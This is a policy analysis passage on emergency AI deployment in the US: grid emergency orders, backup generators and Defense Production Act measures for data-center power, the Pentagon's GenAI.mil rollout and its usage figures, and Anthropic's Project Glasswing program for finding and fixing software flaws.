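The main legal authority is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. The Department of Energy can use it during a war, or when the energy secretary finds an emergency such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment. The department can then order power plants to run and companies to connect their systems temporarily or deliver electricity to one another. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes this as discretion to require almost any temporary change in how the system operates. It lists 39 events since 2000 that led to orders, 23 of them in 2025 or 2026.

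An order can override environmental limits on a plant. Such an order expires after 90 days unless the department renews it, and it should apply only in the hours when the grid needs the power. Repeated renewals kept two coal-fired units in Virginia available from June 2017 to March 2019 while a utility built a transmission project.

Under Section 202(c), the department can order an idle plant to run at short notice, but its orders can only use plants and wires that already exist.

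### Data centers' own generators

Large data centers usually have diesel generators in case the grid fails. In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that he would let them call on these generators in an emergency, and seven operators obtained orders for that winter's storms and cold weather. One was PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., and serves about 11,000 megawatts of data centers.

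PJM asked for another order on June 27, before a heat wave. The Department of Energy granted it on June 30 and, on July 3, extended it until July 7 in *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026). The extension let PJM and local utilities direct data centers and other large industrial and commercial customers to run their backup generators or batteries. PJM could do this only as a last resort, just before or during an Energy Emergency Alert 3, the stage at which operators cut off ordinary customers. Hospitals, 911 call centers, water treatment plants, gas pipelines and military sites were exempt.

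A utility wouldn't necessarily need a data center's cooperation to move it onto its own generators. In an application in May, PJM asked for utilities to be able to disconnect data centers from the grid, which would make the sites switch over automatically, as in a blackout.

On July 2, demand in PJM reached a preliminary record of about 168,000 megawatts, roughly 5,000 more than PJM had forecast when it applied. PJM nearly called on the generators that evening but managed without them. A further order on July 14 included both the backup authority and directions to run specified power plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

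The October emergency came in mild weather. PJM expected demand of only about 112,000 megawatts on October 13, a third below the July record. But about 61,000 megawatts of capacity, a third of the fleet, was out of service, mostly for planned maintenance or construction. That left roughly 118,000 megawatts available. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) announced the order on October 12. The order covered October 13 to 16 and let PJM run some plants beyond the limits in their environmental permits and move data centers to backup power.

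PJM again did not use the data centers' backup generators. It brought back about 10,000 megawatts of generation from maintenance, paid customers to use less and recalled some sales to neighboring grids, according to PJM's *Operations Update* (2026) and Souder's *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (2026). Souder, who heads PJM's system operations, wrote that this was the ninth backup order of the year and that PJM had never used the authority. Postponing more maintenance would have risked leaving plants unready for winter.

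The generators were there as insurance, so the fact that none was used under the nine orders doesn't prove they were useless. But nobody has learned how many would start if utilities disconnected a whole region's data centers, or how long their fuel would last. It also matters to an official planning an AI deployment that the orders gave data centers the lowest priority for grid power so that homes could keep theirs. Existing chips could keep running if the generators worked, but the orders provided no electricity for additional chips.

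### Using the grid's spare hours

Backup power can help a deployment if having it leads a utility to connect a data center sooner. A grid must be able to meet demand on the hottest afternoon and the coldest morning, so much of its capacity is idle the rest of the year. A data center that agrees to switch to backup power during those peaks can use the spare capacity at other times.

In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much room this would create. They used several years of hourly demand data from 22 regional systems, which together account for about 95% of the national peak. They added a constant new demand to each system and assumed that the new users would cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the system's past seasonal peak.

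| Share of their annual electricity that new users give up | New demand the grids could serve | Hours a year with some cutback | Average length of a cutback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Giving up 0.25% of a year's electricity equals shutting down completely for about 22 hours. The cutbacks would be spread over 85 hours because users could usually keep at least half of their supply. Most cutbacks would be short enough for batteries to cover. An AI company could also pause training or send requests to data centers in another region. A company that had already stopped training to serve more users would have less to give up.

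The Duke estimates are probably too generous for any particular site. They compare demand with past peaks and leave out plants under repair and transmission bottlenecks. By that measure, PJM had about 56,000 megawatts to spare on October 13, when it was paying customers to use less. A flexible data center would therefore have to cut back on some mild days as well as hot ones, and it would still need a power line and a substation.

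Even so, this may be the most useful emergency order available. The department estimates that more than 35 gigawatts of backup generation remains unused nationwide. Regulators or a utility could offer an early connection to any finished data center that accepts remote disconnection, and test the arrangement before a crisis.

### Keeping old plants open

A power plant that is about to close is another quick source of electricity, because it already has a crew, fuel and a grid connection. Since May 2025 the Energy Department has ordered seven such plants to stay open in Michigan, Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana, Colorado and Florida. Six burn coal and one burns gas and oil. The Congressional Research Service found that the grid operator does not appear to have asked for the order in any of these cases.

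The Michigan plant, J.H. Campbell, was due to close in 2025, and state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved its replacement. On September 11, 2026, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit threw out an order that had kept the plant open (*People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*). The court held that section 202(c) covers only a risk of substantial harm that requires immediate action by the department specifically. States are responsible for planning for long-term shortages.

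The department issued a seventh order for Campbell on November 13 despite the ruling, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* reports that a coalition of states led by West Virginia has asked the full court to reconsider the ruling.

Under the September ruling, the department would have trouble using section 202(c) to prepare for data centers that might open in three years. It would have a better case if a new model caused a sudden jump in electricity use and threatened a blackout next week. A war would give it a separate legal basis for an order. The statute also covers orders for "delivery", which might let the department send power to a data center ahead of other customers, but someone would surely challenge that in court.

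Keeping old plants open also adds no new supply. Campbell was already supplying the grid before the first order, so the order only prevented a loss. The Energy Department projected in 2025 that US demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, about half of it from data centers. In its model, supply would fall short for 270 to 817 hours a year, depending on how many plants retire, compared with about 8 in the current system. Fewer retirements would remove much of the shortfall, but far from all of it.

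### The five determinations of April 2026

For new equipment, the administration used the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law that authorizes priority contracts. On April 20, 2026, Trump signed five determinations under Title III of the act, covering grid equipment, large-scale energy infrastructure, petroleum, coal and natural gas.

*Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (Federal Register, 2026), on the grid, includes transformers, transmission lines, substations, circuit breakers and the special steel inside transformers. *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (Federal Register, 2026), on large-scale infrastructure, extends to engineering, site preparation, permitting and early-stage financing. Both let the Energy Department pay for purchases and new production under Title III, for example through grants or by taking shares in a company, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The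 determinations also waive the act's usual conditions for such spending.

They don't let the department tell a transformer factory whose order to fill first. That power is in section 101, part of Title I. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), from the news site FingerLakes1, explains that a September 2026 order by Trump lets the secretaries of energy, the interior and commerce each use the delegated section 101 powers independently. Disputes over energy between the Energy and Interior departments go to the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body. If several departments gave priority to different orders at the same factory, they could cause the same problem as at Thordarson in 1944, when too many customers held the top rating. The September order did not itself direct any equipment to anyone.

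Funding is also limited. Pillsbury counts at least $4.4 billion that Congress put into the act's Title III fund from fiscal year 2020 through 2025, plus $1 billion that a 2025 law provided for carrying out the act. Energy must share this money with other industries, and a single large gas plant can cost more than $1 billion.

By late 2026 the spending had mostly not gone beyond announcements. In the autumn the Department of Energy said it intended to use DPA money for a second high-voltage link between two regions of Alaska (*Energy Department Announces Alaska Railbelt Transmission Project to Receive Defense Production Act*, 2026). It announced a similar plan for more transmission capacity in Virginia, which has a large cluster of data centers, and West Virginia (*Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project to Receive Defense*, 2026). Apparently none of the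 DPA money had yet produced a working power line or transformer factory, though seven months would have been very fast for either.

A larger sum went to improving existing lines. In September the department awarded $1.9 billion to projects that it expects to add 23 gigawatts of grid capacity, according to *Advanced transmission projects get $1.9B in DOE funding* (Howland, 2026). The added capacity would let the grid carry more electricity but wouldn't generate any. The money seems to have come from an older grant program. *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that this program was running out by October, which is one reason the department was turning to DPA funds.

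### From rented turbines to reactors

The table gives rough times for a buyer starting now.

| Source of power | Rough time until it helps | What usually sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Backup generators at large users | Minutes to hours | Permission, fuel and switching equipment |
| Plants about to close | None, if they are still running | Crews, fuel and repairs |
| Rented turbines, engines and batteries | Months | How many are available |
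| New on-site turbines and engines | One to three years | Factory queues and air permits |
| New large gas plants | Four to seven years | Turbines, transformers and construction |
| New long-distance transmission lines | About ten years | Routes, permits and lawsuits |
| New large nuclear reactors | Ten years or more | Licensing and construction |

Batteries only store electricity, but they can charge overnight and power a data center during a short peak in demand. On-site turbines and engines generate electricity, so they can serve a site without an adequate grid connection if a pipeline can supply enough gas.

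In January 2026 GE Vernova, the main American manufacturer of large gas turbines, reported about 83 gigawatts of orders and reservations. It planned to raise output to about 20 gigawatts a year by the middle of 2026, and at that rate a new customer would wait roughly four years.

The government could use a priority order under section 101 to shorten that wait for itself, but this would delay other buyers. At 20 gigawatts a year, turbines for a 7-gigawatt AI project would take a little over four months of GE Vernova's output. The project would still need buildings, pipelines and transformers, and a large plant often takes two or three years to build.

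Buyers also wait years for transformers. In the second quarter of 2025 the research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. Waits of two to four years remained common in early 2026. On October 30 the Department of Energy offered more than $230 million for domestic manufacturing of grid equipment (*Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity to Strengthen America's Grid*, 2026).

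Building transmission can temporarily weaken the grid, because much of PJM's construction replaces or upgrades existing lines, which crews have to switch off while they work. They try to do this in spring and autumn, but warm weather and constant demand from data centers are leaving fewer safe days. An urgent program to upgrade many lines at once could therefore cause more days like October 13.

Nuclear power is too slow for a sudden deployment unless the reactor already exists. Construction of the first new reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began in 2013, and the reactor entered commercial operation in 2023. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the reactor's owner aimed to restart it within about three or four years.

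### Would chips or power run short first?

In July 2025 Berg and Ho calculated what an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program would need. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US economic output, which would be about $122 billion a year today. Apollo peaked at 0.8%, or $244 billion. Spending $244 billion a year for three years would buy enough chips for a training run of about $1.2 \times 10^{29}$ operations in 100 days.

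Berg and Ho checked this against the trend in Nvidia's sales. If the government pooled the AI chips already in the United States with those American buyers would get through 2027, it would have about 27 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 16 million running worldwide at the end of 2025. These chips could perform about $3 \times 10^{29}$ operations in 100 days. They settled on an estimate of $2 \times 10^{29}$ by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4.

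Berg and Ho estimated that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They assumed that all of this power had to be supplied in one place, the hardest case for the grid. They compared this with 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity due in 2027 that companies had not yet planned in 2021. The plants might cost about $8 billion, so the project could pay far above the normal price to get them sooner. They concluded that chips would limit the project before power did.

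The 7.4 gigawatts may be too low. Berg and Ho assumed 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s and another 10% for cooling and other overhead. At that rate the full set of chips would need

$$27\text{ million} \times \frac{10{,}200\text{ W}}{8} \times 1.1 \approx 38\text{ GW}$$

Berg and Ho also assumed that newer chips would be more efficient and that the chips would run at 40% utilization. The utilization assumption cuts 38 gigawatts to 15, and chips about twice as efficient would cut that to 7.4. But a chip performing 40% of its theoretical maximum calculations can still draw most of its full power. If running at 40% utilization doesn't reduce power demand, the project needs about 18.5 gigawatts, twice the planned gas capacity they were counting on.

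They acknowledge that much of this gas capacity was going to data centers anyway. Moving it to a national project would leave those data centers without power. They also suggest expanding projects in Texas and Pennsylvania with electricity requisitioned from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act. But the act no longer allows requisition, so the government would need another legal basis.

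Unlike their project, an emergency deployment can use chips spread across many places with some spare power, because those chips only have to answer users' requests. The Duke estimate of 76 gigawatts of spare capacity is about four times the higher figure of 18.5 gigawatts, but the new users would have to accept interruptions, and the spare capacity would not always be where the data centers are.

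A lack of electricity has already delayed the use of chips in some places. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in the autumn of 2025 that the company's biggest problem was a shortage of power and of finished buildings close to power, and that it could end up with chips in storage that it couldn't plug in. That November, Bloomberg reported that two new data centers in Santa Clara, California, with a combined capacity of nearly 100 megawatts, were empty. The city's utility didn't expect to finish upgrading its system until 2028.

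These cases don't show that power was the binding constraint for the whole country. A few months later, developers were struggling to find chips to rent, and memory shortages were limiting how many new ones factories could make. Forecasts of electricity demand also include data centers that may never open. PJM planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 megawatts of new supply, but it could shrink to as little as 630 megawatts after utilities lowered their forecasts, according to *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026).

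An official could find out which shortage matters by counting equipment. Unused chips in warehouses would indicate a shortage of power or buildings, and empty racks with a live power connection a shortage of chips. The answer could differ between Virginia and Texas. Electricity might hardly matter in the first weeks, because the chips that an order can reassign are already running.

### Who pays when data centers go first

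Campbell's owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open. It wants to recover its costs from electricity customers, and federal regulators are deciding how to divide those costs. Households may pay for a plant that their state had arranged to replace with cheaper power.

Data centers can raise other people's bills even without an emergency order. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in future years, and customers cover the cost. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $23 billion, roughly half the cost of three recent auctions, to existing and expected data centers.

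Disputes over who pays can also delay new power supply. PJM had planned to take offers for its emergency purchase starting September 30, 2026. Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’ as country’s largest grid operator delays power*, reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and that PJM postponed the purchase. A government that decided in advance who pays could start building sooner.

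Diesel generators expose people nearby to harmful exhaust, and an order that relaxes a plant's pollution limits lets it emit more. When PJM restricts exports, neighboring grid operators lose electricity they had hoped to buy. During a real shortage, a utility could protect data centers only by cutting off other customers.

In a war, that could include weapons suppliers. CSIS's *Energy Infrastructure and the Defense Industrial Base* estimates that making the materials for full wartime weapons production would take 17.4 petajoules of energy a year, or about 550 megawatts on average. That is probably an underestimate, but it is less than the computers at Colossus 2 alone can draw. The difficulty is that PJM's region has about half of US aluminum capacity and more than half of titanium capacity, as well as many data centers. During the Second World War, the government surveyed the country's power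 supply, controlled where companies built power plants and required utilities to share electricity, while demand grew by 68% between 1939 and 1945.

Chip factories can also lose power in a grid emergency. In February 2021, when a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas grid, officials asked Samsung, NXP and Infineon to shut down their plants so that homes could have the power. The companies lost weeks of production and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of wafers. If a utility cut off a factory like that to keep an AI service running, the supply of chips could be lower for months after the power came back.

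## A workforce ordered to adopt AI: the Pentagon's GenAI.mil

Even with enough chips and power, a government that orders an emergency deployment still has to get people to use the model. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried this with about three million soldiers, civilians and contractors. On December 9, 2025, it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives them access to commercial AI models for unclassified work. The first was a government version of Google's Gemini.

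At the launch, the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, promised that all three million would have AI on their desktops by the end of the week, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told them in a memo to "log in, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately".

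Many workers had no warning of the rollout. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a senior Army official and colleagues wondered whether someone had hacked their computers when they saw a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI". By the next morning, posters and an email from Hegseth had made clear that the pop-up was genuine, according to an official news story carried by Joint Base San Antonio.

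### Deadlines and waivers

Hegseth followed up on January 9, 2026, with an AI strategy memo that set deadlines. In it, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach staff within 30 days of public release, and made meeting that deadline a main criterion for future model purchases. The department also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. Hegseth listed security approvals, testing, contracting and hiring among the obstacles to remove. Any office that refused the AI office's data request had seven days to justify the refusal.

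Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (models not behaving as intended). The strategy treats AI as a race, so it resembles the kind of emergency order a government might issue for a new model.

The armed services added their own orders. A Navy memo in January made GenAI.mil mandatory for this kind of work and gave commands until April 30 to move to it, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reports that five of the six military branches had adopted the site by early February. The Air Force was closing its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, while the Army let its people keep using their older tools.

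### What "user" means

In June 2026 Michael said the Pentagon had gone from 80,000 AI users in December to 1.5 million. He said that before GenAI.mil, people didn't know where to go, what they could use AI for or what the rules were, and "we just blew through that". He also said that many staff already used chatbots at home, and that the department shared examples of how colleagues were using AI, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*.

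Another official, Jacob Glassman, attributes more of the adoption to pressure. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, he describes staff as "pressurized to use it" and leaders as "cattle-driving" work onto the site. The department had also lost many people to a resignation program just as the war with Iran increased its workload. Clear rules, a single website, pressure from bosses and overwork all came within a few months, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

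The starting figure of 80,000 is doubtful too. NIPRGPT alone had attracted 700,000 users by the time the Air Force shut it down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, takes the 80,000 to mean users of commercial tools, which would exclude NIPRGPT. If that's right, many of GenAI.mil's early users had already used AI at work and moved over from NIPRGPT as it was closing.

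The later figures mix daily users with people who have used the site at least once. Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", and The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported this as 1.5 million daily users of GenAI.mil. But in the same month a Department of War notice put the number of people who "have used" the site at over 1.6 million, which includes anyone who tried it once in December and never came back.

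The amount of use also makes 1.5 million daily users hard to believe. By May 22 the site had 1.3 million users, who had sent more than 57 million prompts since the launch, according to an official post reported in CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per user in five and a half months, or roughly two a week. The site averaged about 350,000 prompts a day, or 500,000 per working day. If a daily user sends five prompts a day, the site had about 100,000 daily users on an average working day.

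Use was presumably higher in May than in December. If it had risen steadily from zero, it would have reached about a million prompts per working day by late May, too few for 1.5 million people to send one each. Michael may have been counting other AI tools as well, or speaking loosely.

| Date | People | What the figure covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | "AI users", probably of commercial tools | DefenseScoop |
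| February 2, 2026 | 1.1 million | Unique users to date | DefenseScoop |
| April 23 | 1.2 million | "Discrete users" | DefenseScoop |
| May 22 | 1.3 million | Users, apparently to date | CDO Magazine |
| June 12 | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" | DefenseScoop |
| Late June | 1.6 million | People who "have used" the site | Department of War |
| August 31 | 1.7 million | Unique users to date | Military Times |

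GenAI.mil gained 1.1 million users in its first eight weeks but only about 100,000 more in the next eleven. Growth picked up again in May and June, perhaps partly because of the Navy's April deadline, and then stalled. The site had almost 1.7 million users at the start of July (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*) and hardly any more two months later.

In late September a top official said the site had more than 2 million users in a single week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. That is more than the total number of people who had used the site by August 31. If both counts are right, at least 300,000 people started within about three weeks, and probably many more, since some earlier users must have skipped that week. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31 could explain the jump, but so could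 a change in counting, such as counting someone who tried all three models three times. If the counting did not change, about two-thirds of the workforce now uses the site in a given week, which would be the best evidence so far of regular use.

### Seven months to add ChatGPT

The Pentagon and OpenAI announced on February 9, 2026, that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, and staff got access 203 days later, on August 31. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a custom version running in government-authorized cloud infrastructure. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI already had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, which it had held since June 2025.

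Much of the delay came from security work. A lot of Pentagon paperwork is *controlled unclassified information* (CUI), such as procurement plans, which isn't secret but which staff may not paste into a public chatbot. To handle it, ChatGPT had to clear *Impact Level 5*, the Pentagon's highest cloud-security standard for unclassified data. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes current and former officials on what this involves. Put in order, the work looks roughly like this:

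1. Engineers build an environment separate from the commercial product. They find the computing power, keep track of users and their different security conditions, compile the data the model will draw on, and try to anticipate what people will ask of it.
2. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network, oversees that construction. Meanwhile the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.
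3. An official grants an *authority to operate*, which formally accepts whatever risk remains.
4. The department opens the model to staff.

Work on the special version began in February. In mid-June OpenAI expected to launch in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*), so the first four months probably went mostly on building and testing. The final delay of about eight weeks has no public explanation. A former official told Nextgov that the whole process is "arduous", and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that an authority to operate can take up to two years. By then the model may be out of date (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The department is trying out AI agents that would do some of the paperwork.

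Gemini had reached staff much faster because Google had done this work earlier. It ran on a commercial cloud that already had Impact Level 5 authorization, according to Google Cloud (2025). In stock-and-flow terms, an authorized cloud is stock. Its approval had taken months, but because that was finished before any order, Hegseth could open Gemini to three million people in a day.

ChatGPT's 203 days are almost seven times the 30 days that the January strategy allows, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the 30-day rule is meant for new models, and the Pentagon was adding a new supplier and had to build a new environment. Once that environment exists, replacing one version of ChatGPT with the next should be much quicker. An emergency planner would still have to assume the longer wait if the crucial new model came from a company not already on the site.

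The Barrier Removal Board could probably have shortened the process somewhat. It could waive or simplify paperwork that department policy requires and tell one office to accept another's approval, but it couldn't waive the engineering. It could perhaps skip the NSA's attempts to break into the system, but then a foreign spy might be the first to find a flaw in a system holding the paperwork of the whole US military. Orders have sped up contracting more. Stanley says the AI office has cut the time to award some agreements from years to as little as 45 days.

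Announcements also came before access. In February, Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) described xAI's Grok as having joined the site three days before Christmas. The December step was apparently only an agreement, since Grok and ChatGPT both went live on August 31, about eight months later.

Anthropic's Claude was never added to GenAI.mil. Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for any lawful purpose. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that a federal judge ruled in August that the designation was illegal. If the best model in a crisis belonged to a company with similar objections, negotiating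 terms could take longer than security testing.

### Training came after the order

On launch day, the Pentagon promised free training for everyone (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). But users told reporters that month they had received no training or guidance (SOAA, *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*). Some struggled to fit the tool into their work, and others weren't sure how far to trust it over their own judgment (BGR, *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*).

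Other critics complained that the department seemed to have ordered nearly everyone to use the site without first evaluating it rigorously. They worried that sensitive data could leak and that adversaries could tamper with the models' training data. The department said little in reply. An expert quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine warned that these systems can be quite unreliable and that users may trust them too much.

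Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, gave a House subcommittee the first useful training figure in May. By then the department had trained more than 30,000 people, equal to about 2.5% of the site's over 1.2 million users. At that pace, training three million people would take more than 40 years.

That projection is too pessimistic, because recorded lessons can reach everyone at once and the department may not have counted people who watched them. But Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up and that there was a waiting list. A waiting list for lessons six months after Hegseth told staff to start immediately suggests that there were too few instructors.

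The shortage of training didn't stop people from logging in. A clerk who asks a chatbot to draft a job description needs far less preparation than a wartime pilot, and a bad first draft does little harm. Lack of training matters more when the user can't easily spot a mistake or is building a tool for colleagues.

Staff have built many such tools. In March Google added a feature that lets people without programming skills make *agents*, or versions of Gemini set up for a particular task (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*). Glassman said in April that staff had built 100,000. Stanley's figure in May was over 60,000, perhaps because he was counting only agents that the department had put into service. By late May people had run about 870,000 agent sessions, or 9 to 15 per agent over some ten weeks, so many agents were probably experiments that nobody opened after the first few days.

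*Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) reports that in May the AI office also formed a task force to place AI experts inside military units. Its members worked with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, and said they cut some tasks there from days to minutes, according to Executive Gov. This looks more like integration than anything the launch produced, but it takes up the time of AI experts, who are the scarcest staff.

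### The 200-hour report

Michael's most quoted example was a yearly report to Congress. He said an employee could load all the papers into GenAI.mil and get a draft in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. He gave the example during a talk and did not name the report, say who had timed the work, or mention how long people spent checking the result. The figure is plausible for a first draft, but it is very weak evidence about the department as a whole.

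Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, according to Government Accountability Office figures that Rogelberg cites. Saving 195 hours on each would free 273,000 hours a year, equal to about 130 full-time employees in a workforce of three million. A large gain would have to come from much more common work, such as logistics, contracting or maintenance records.

Glassman told a similar story, about a short-handed team that used the site to write a report for Congress in about a week. The team called the report its best in five years, but it was judging its own work, and its boss was promoting the tool.

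The department gave Congress a more detailed example in May. Nine writers at the XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, according to Military Times. Such an order traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. But the department chose this example as a success story, and it's unclear how good the order was. The comparison is also with the traditional process rather than with a similar team working without AI, and a hand-picked team with a deadline might have taken less than six months anyway.

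The January strategy required the AI office to measure both use and effect on missions, and to use the results to guide spending. By April Glassman was saying that there wouldn't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the efficiency gains, and comparing the problem to measuring what offices gained from replacing typewriters with Microsoft Word. The comparison is fair, except that generative AI can invent sources. The department could have people check a sample of reports for errors without knowing which ones used AI. The Next Web noted that, as of June, the department had published no error rates or quality assessments. If staff can draft much faster, the time it takes to check drafts could become the new limit, as it can in software teams.

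Not everyone can use the site for their main work. Navy rules forbid entering personally identifiable or health information, which rules out much of the work of personnel offices and clinics. Glassman doubted that use would ever reach 100%, because the department employs many mechanics who don't spend the day at a computer.

Some offices have changed how they work. The Army's doctrine writers use GenAI.mil's tools to suggest ideas, correct grammar and analyze reports from exercises, according to Task & Purpose. They had already gradually started using AI with an older Army chatbot, and GenAI.mil gave them better models.

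### Classified and combat work

GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work. On launch day Michael spoke of taking the models to higher classification levels, and the Pentagon promised them "at all classification levels" in its January strategy. At the end of June Stanley was still only "looking at" the move. Michael explained in June that secret and top secret work needs a specialized cloud cut off from other networks, so the Pentagon can't simply rent more space from a commercial provider. It has asked Congress for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them. Rogelberg reports that in May the Pentagon also signed agreements with eight companies for operational use of their AI tools.

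Units do use AI to plan operations. Three officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division describe a training exercise in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point. The staff talked through their plan for twenty minutes while software transcribed them. Within another thirty minutes, an AI tool that had learned the format of Army orders turned the transcript into a first draft. The officers had reorganized a planning meeting around the tool, a small-scale example of integration. They don't identify the tool as GenAI.mil.

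The military's main AI system for combat is the Maven Smart System, which combines drone footage, intelligence and maps for commanders. It has over 50,000 users. In Stanley's account, Maven and a related data platform helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks and cut the time to coordinate strikes across the region from weeks to hours. The number of users rose fourfold during the war. Stanley, who heads the office that runs the system, made these claims to the lawmakers who fund it. Faster targeting isn't necessarily more accurate. Michael has said that people still draw up the target lists without AI, and that AI then helps decide when to strike.

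A war could quadruple Maven's users in weeks only because most of the integration had already been done. Stanley calls Maven the result of a seven-year effort that began in 2017 with software to spot threats in drone video. The software could find threats, but it helped little while analysts had to switch between eight unconnected screens and copy results into PowerPoint. The engineers then moved in with the units, studied how people made decisions and rebuilt the tools to fit.

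GenAI.mil had no such preparation, so the order did more to spread use of the tool than to reorganize work around it. Hegseth could give nearly everyone access within days because Google's cloud was already approved. More than a million people had tried the site within two months, though some of them had moved over from NIPRGPT, and by May the average user was sending only a couple of prompts a week. If September's weekly count holds up, most of the workforce made a habit of using it within ten months. Integration is the work of a few units, some offices and a task force led by two captains, a small group to reorganize the work of three million people.

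## Project Glasswing: a restricted release to find and fix software flaws

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, but gave access only to selected organizations, including Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. The model was unusually good at finding *vulnerabilities*, flaws in software that an attacker can exploit. Anthropic wanted these organizations to repair important software before other developers had similar models, and it called the effort Project Glasswing.

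This was an emergency deployment with an unknown deadline. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the first results, from May 22. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had fixed, but it said the binding constraint on software security was now checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them.

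### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 *open-source* projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Companies build this code into their own products, but volunteers often maintain it. A flaw in one of these projects usually goes through five steps:

1. A Claude model examines the code and lists *candidates*, the flaws it suspects.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce each candidate, judges how serious it is and writes a report.
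3. Anthropic or the firm sends the report privately to the project's *maintainers*, who decide what goes into the code.
4. The maintainers write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else and release a new version.
5. Everyone who uses the software installs the new version.

More computing power speeds up the first step, but people do most of the rest. By May 22 the model had listed 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those. About 91% were real flaws, and 62% deserved a high or critical rating.

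Maintainers were already flooded with worthless AI-written bug reports, so the checking was worth doing. Even so, some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

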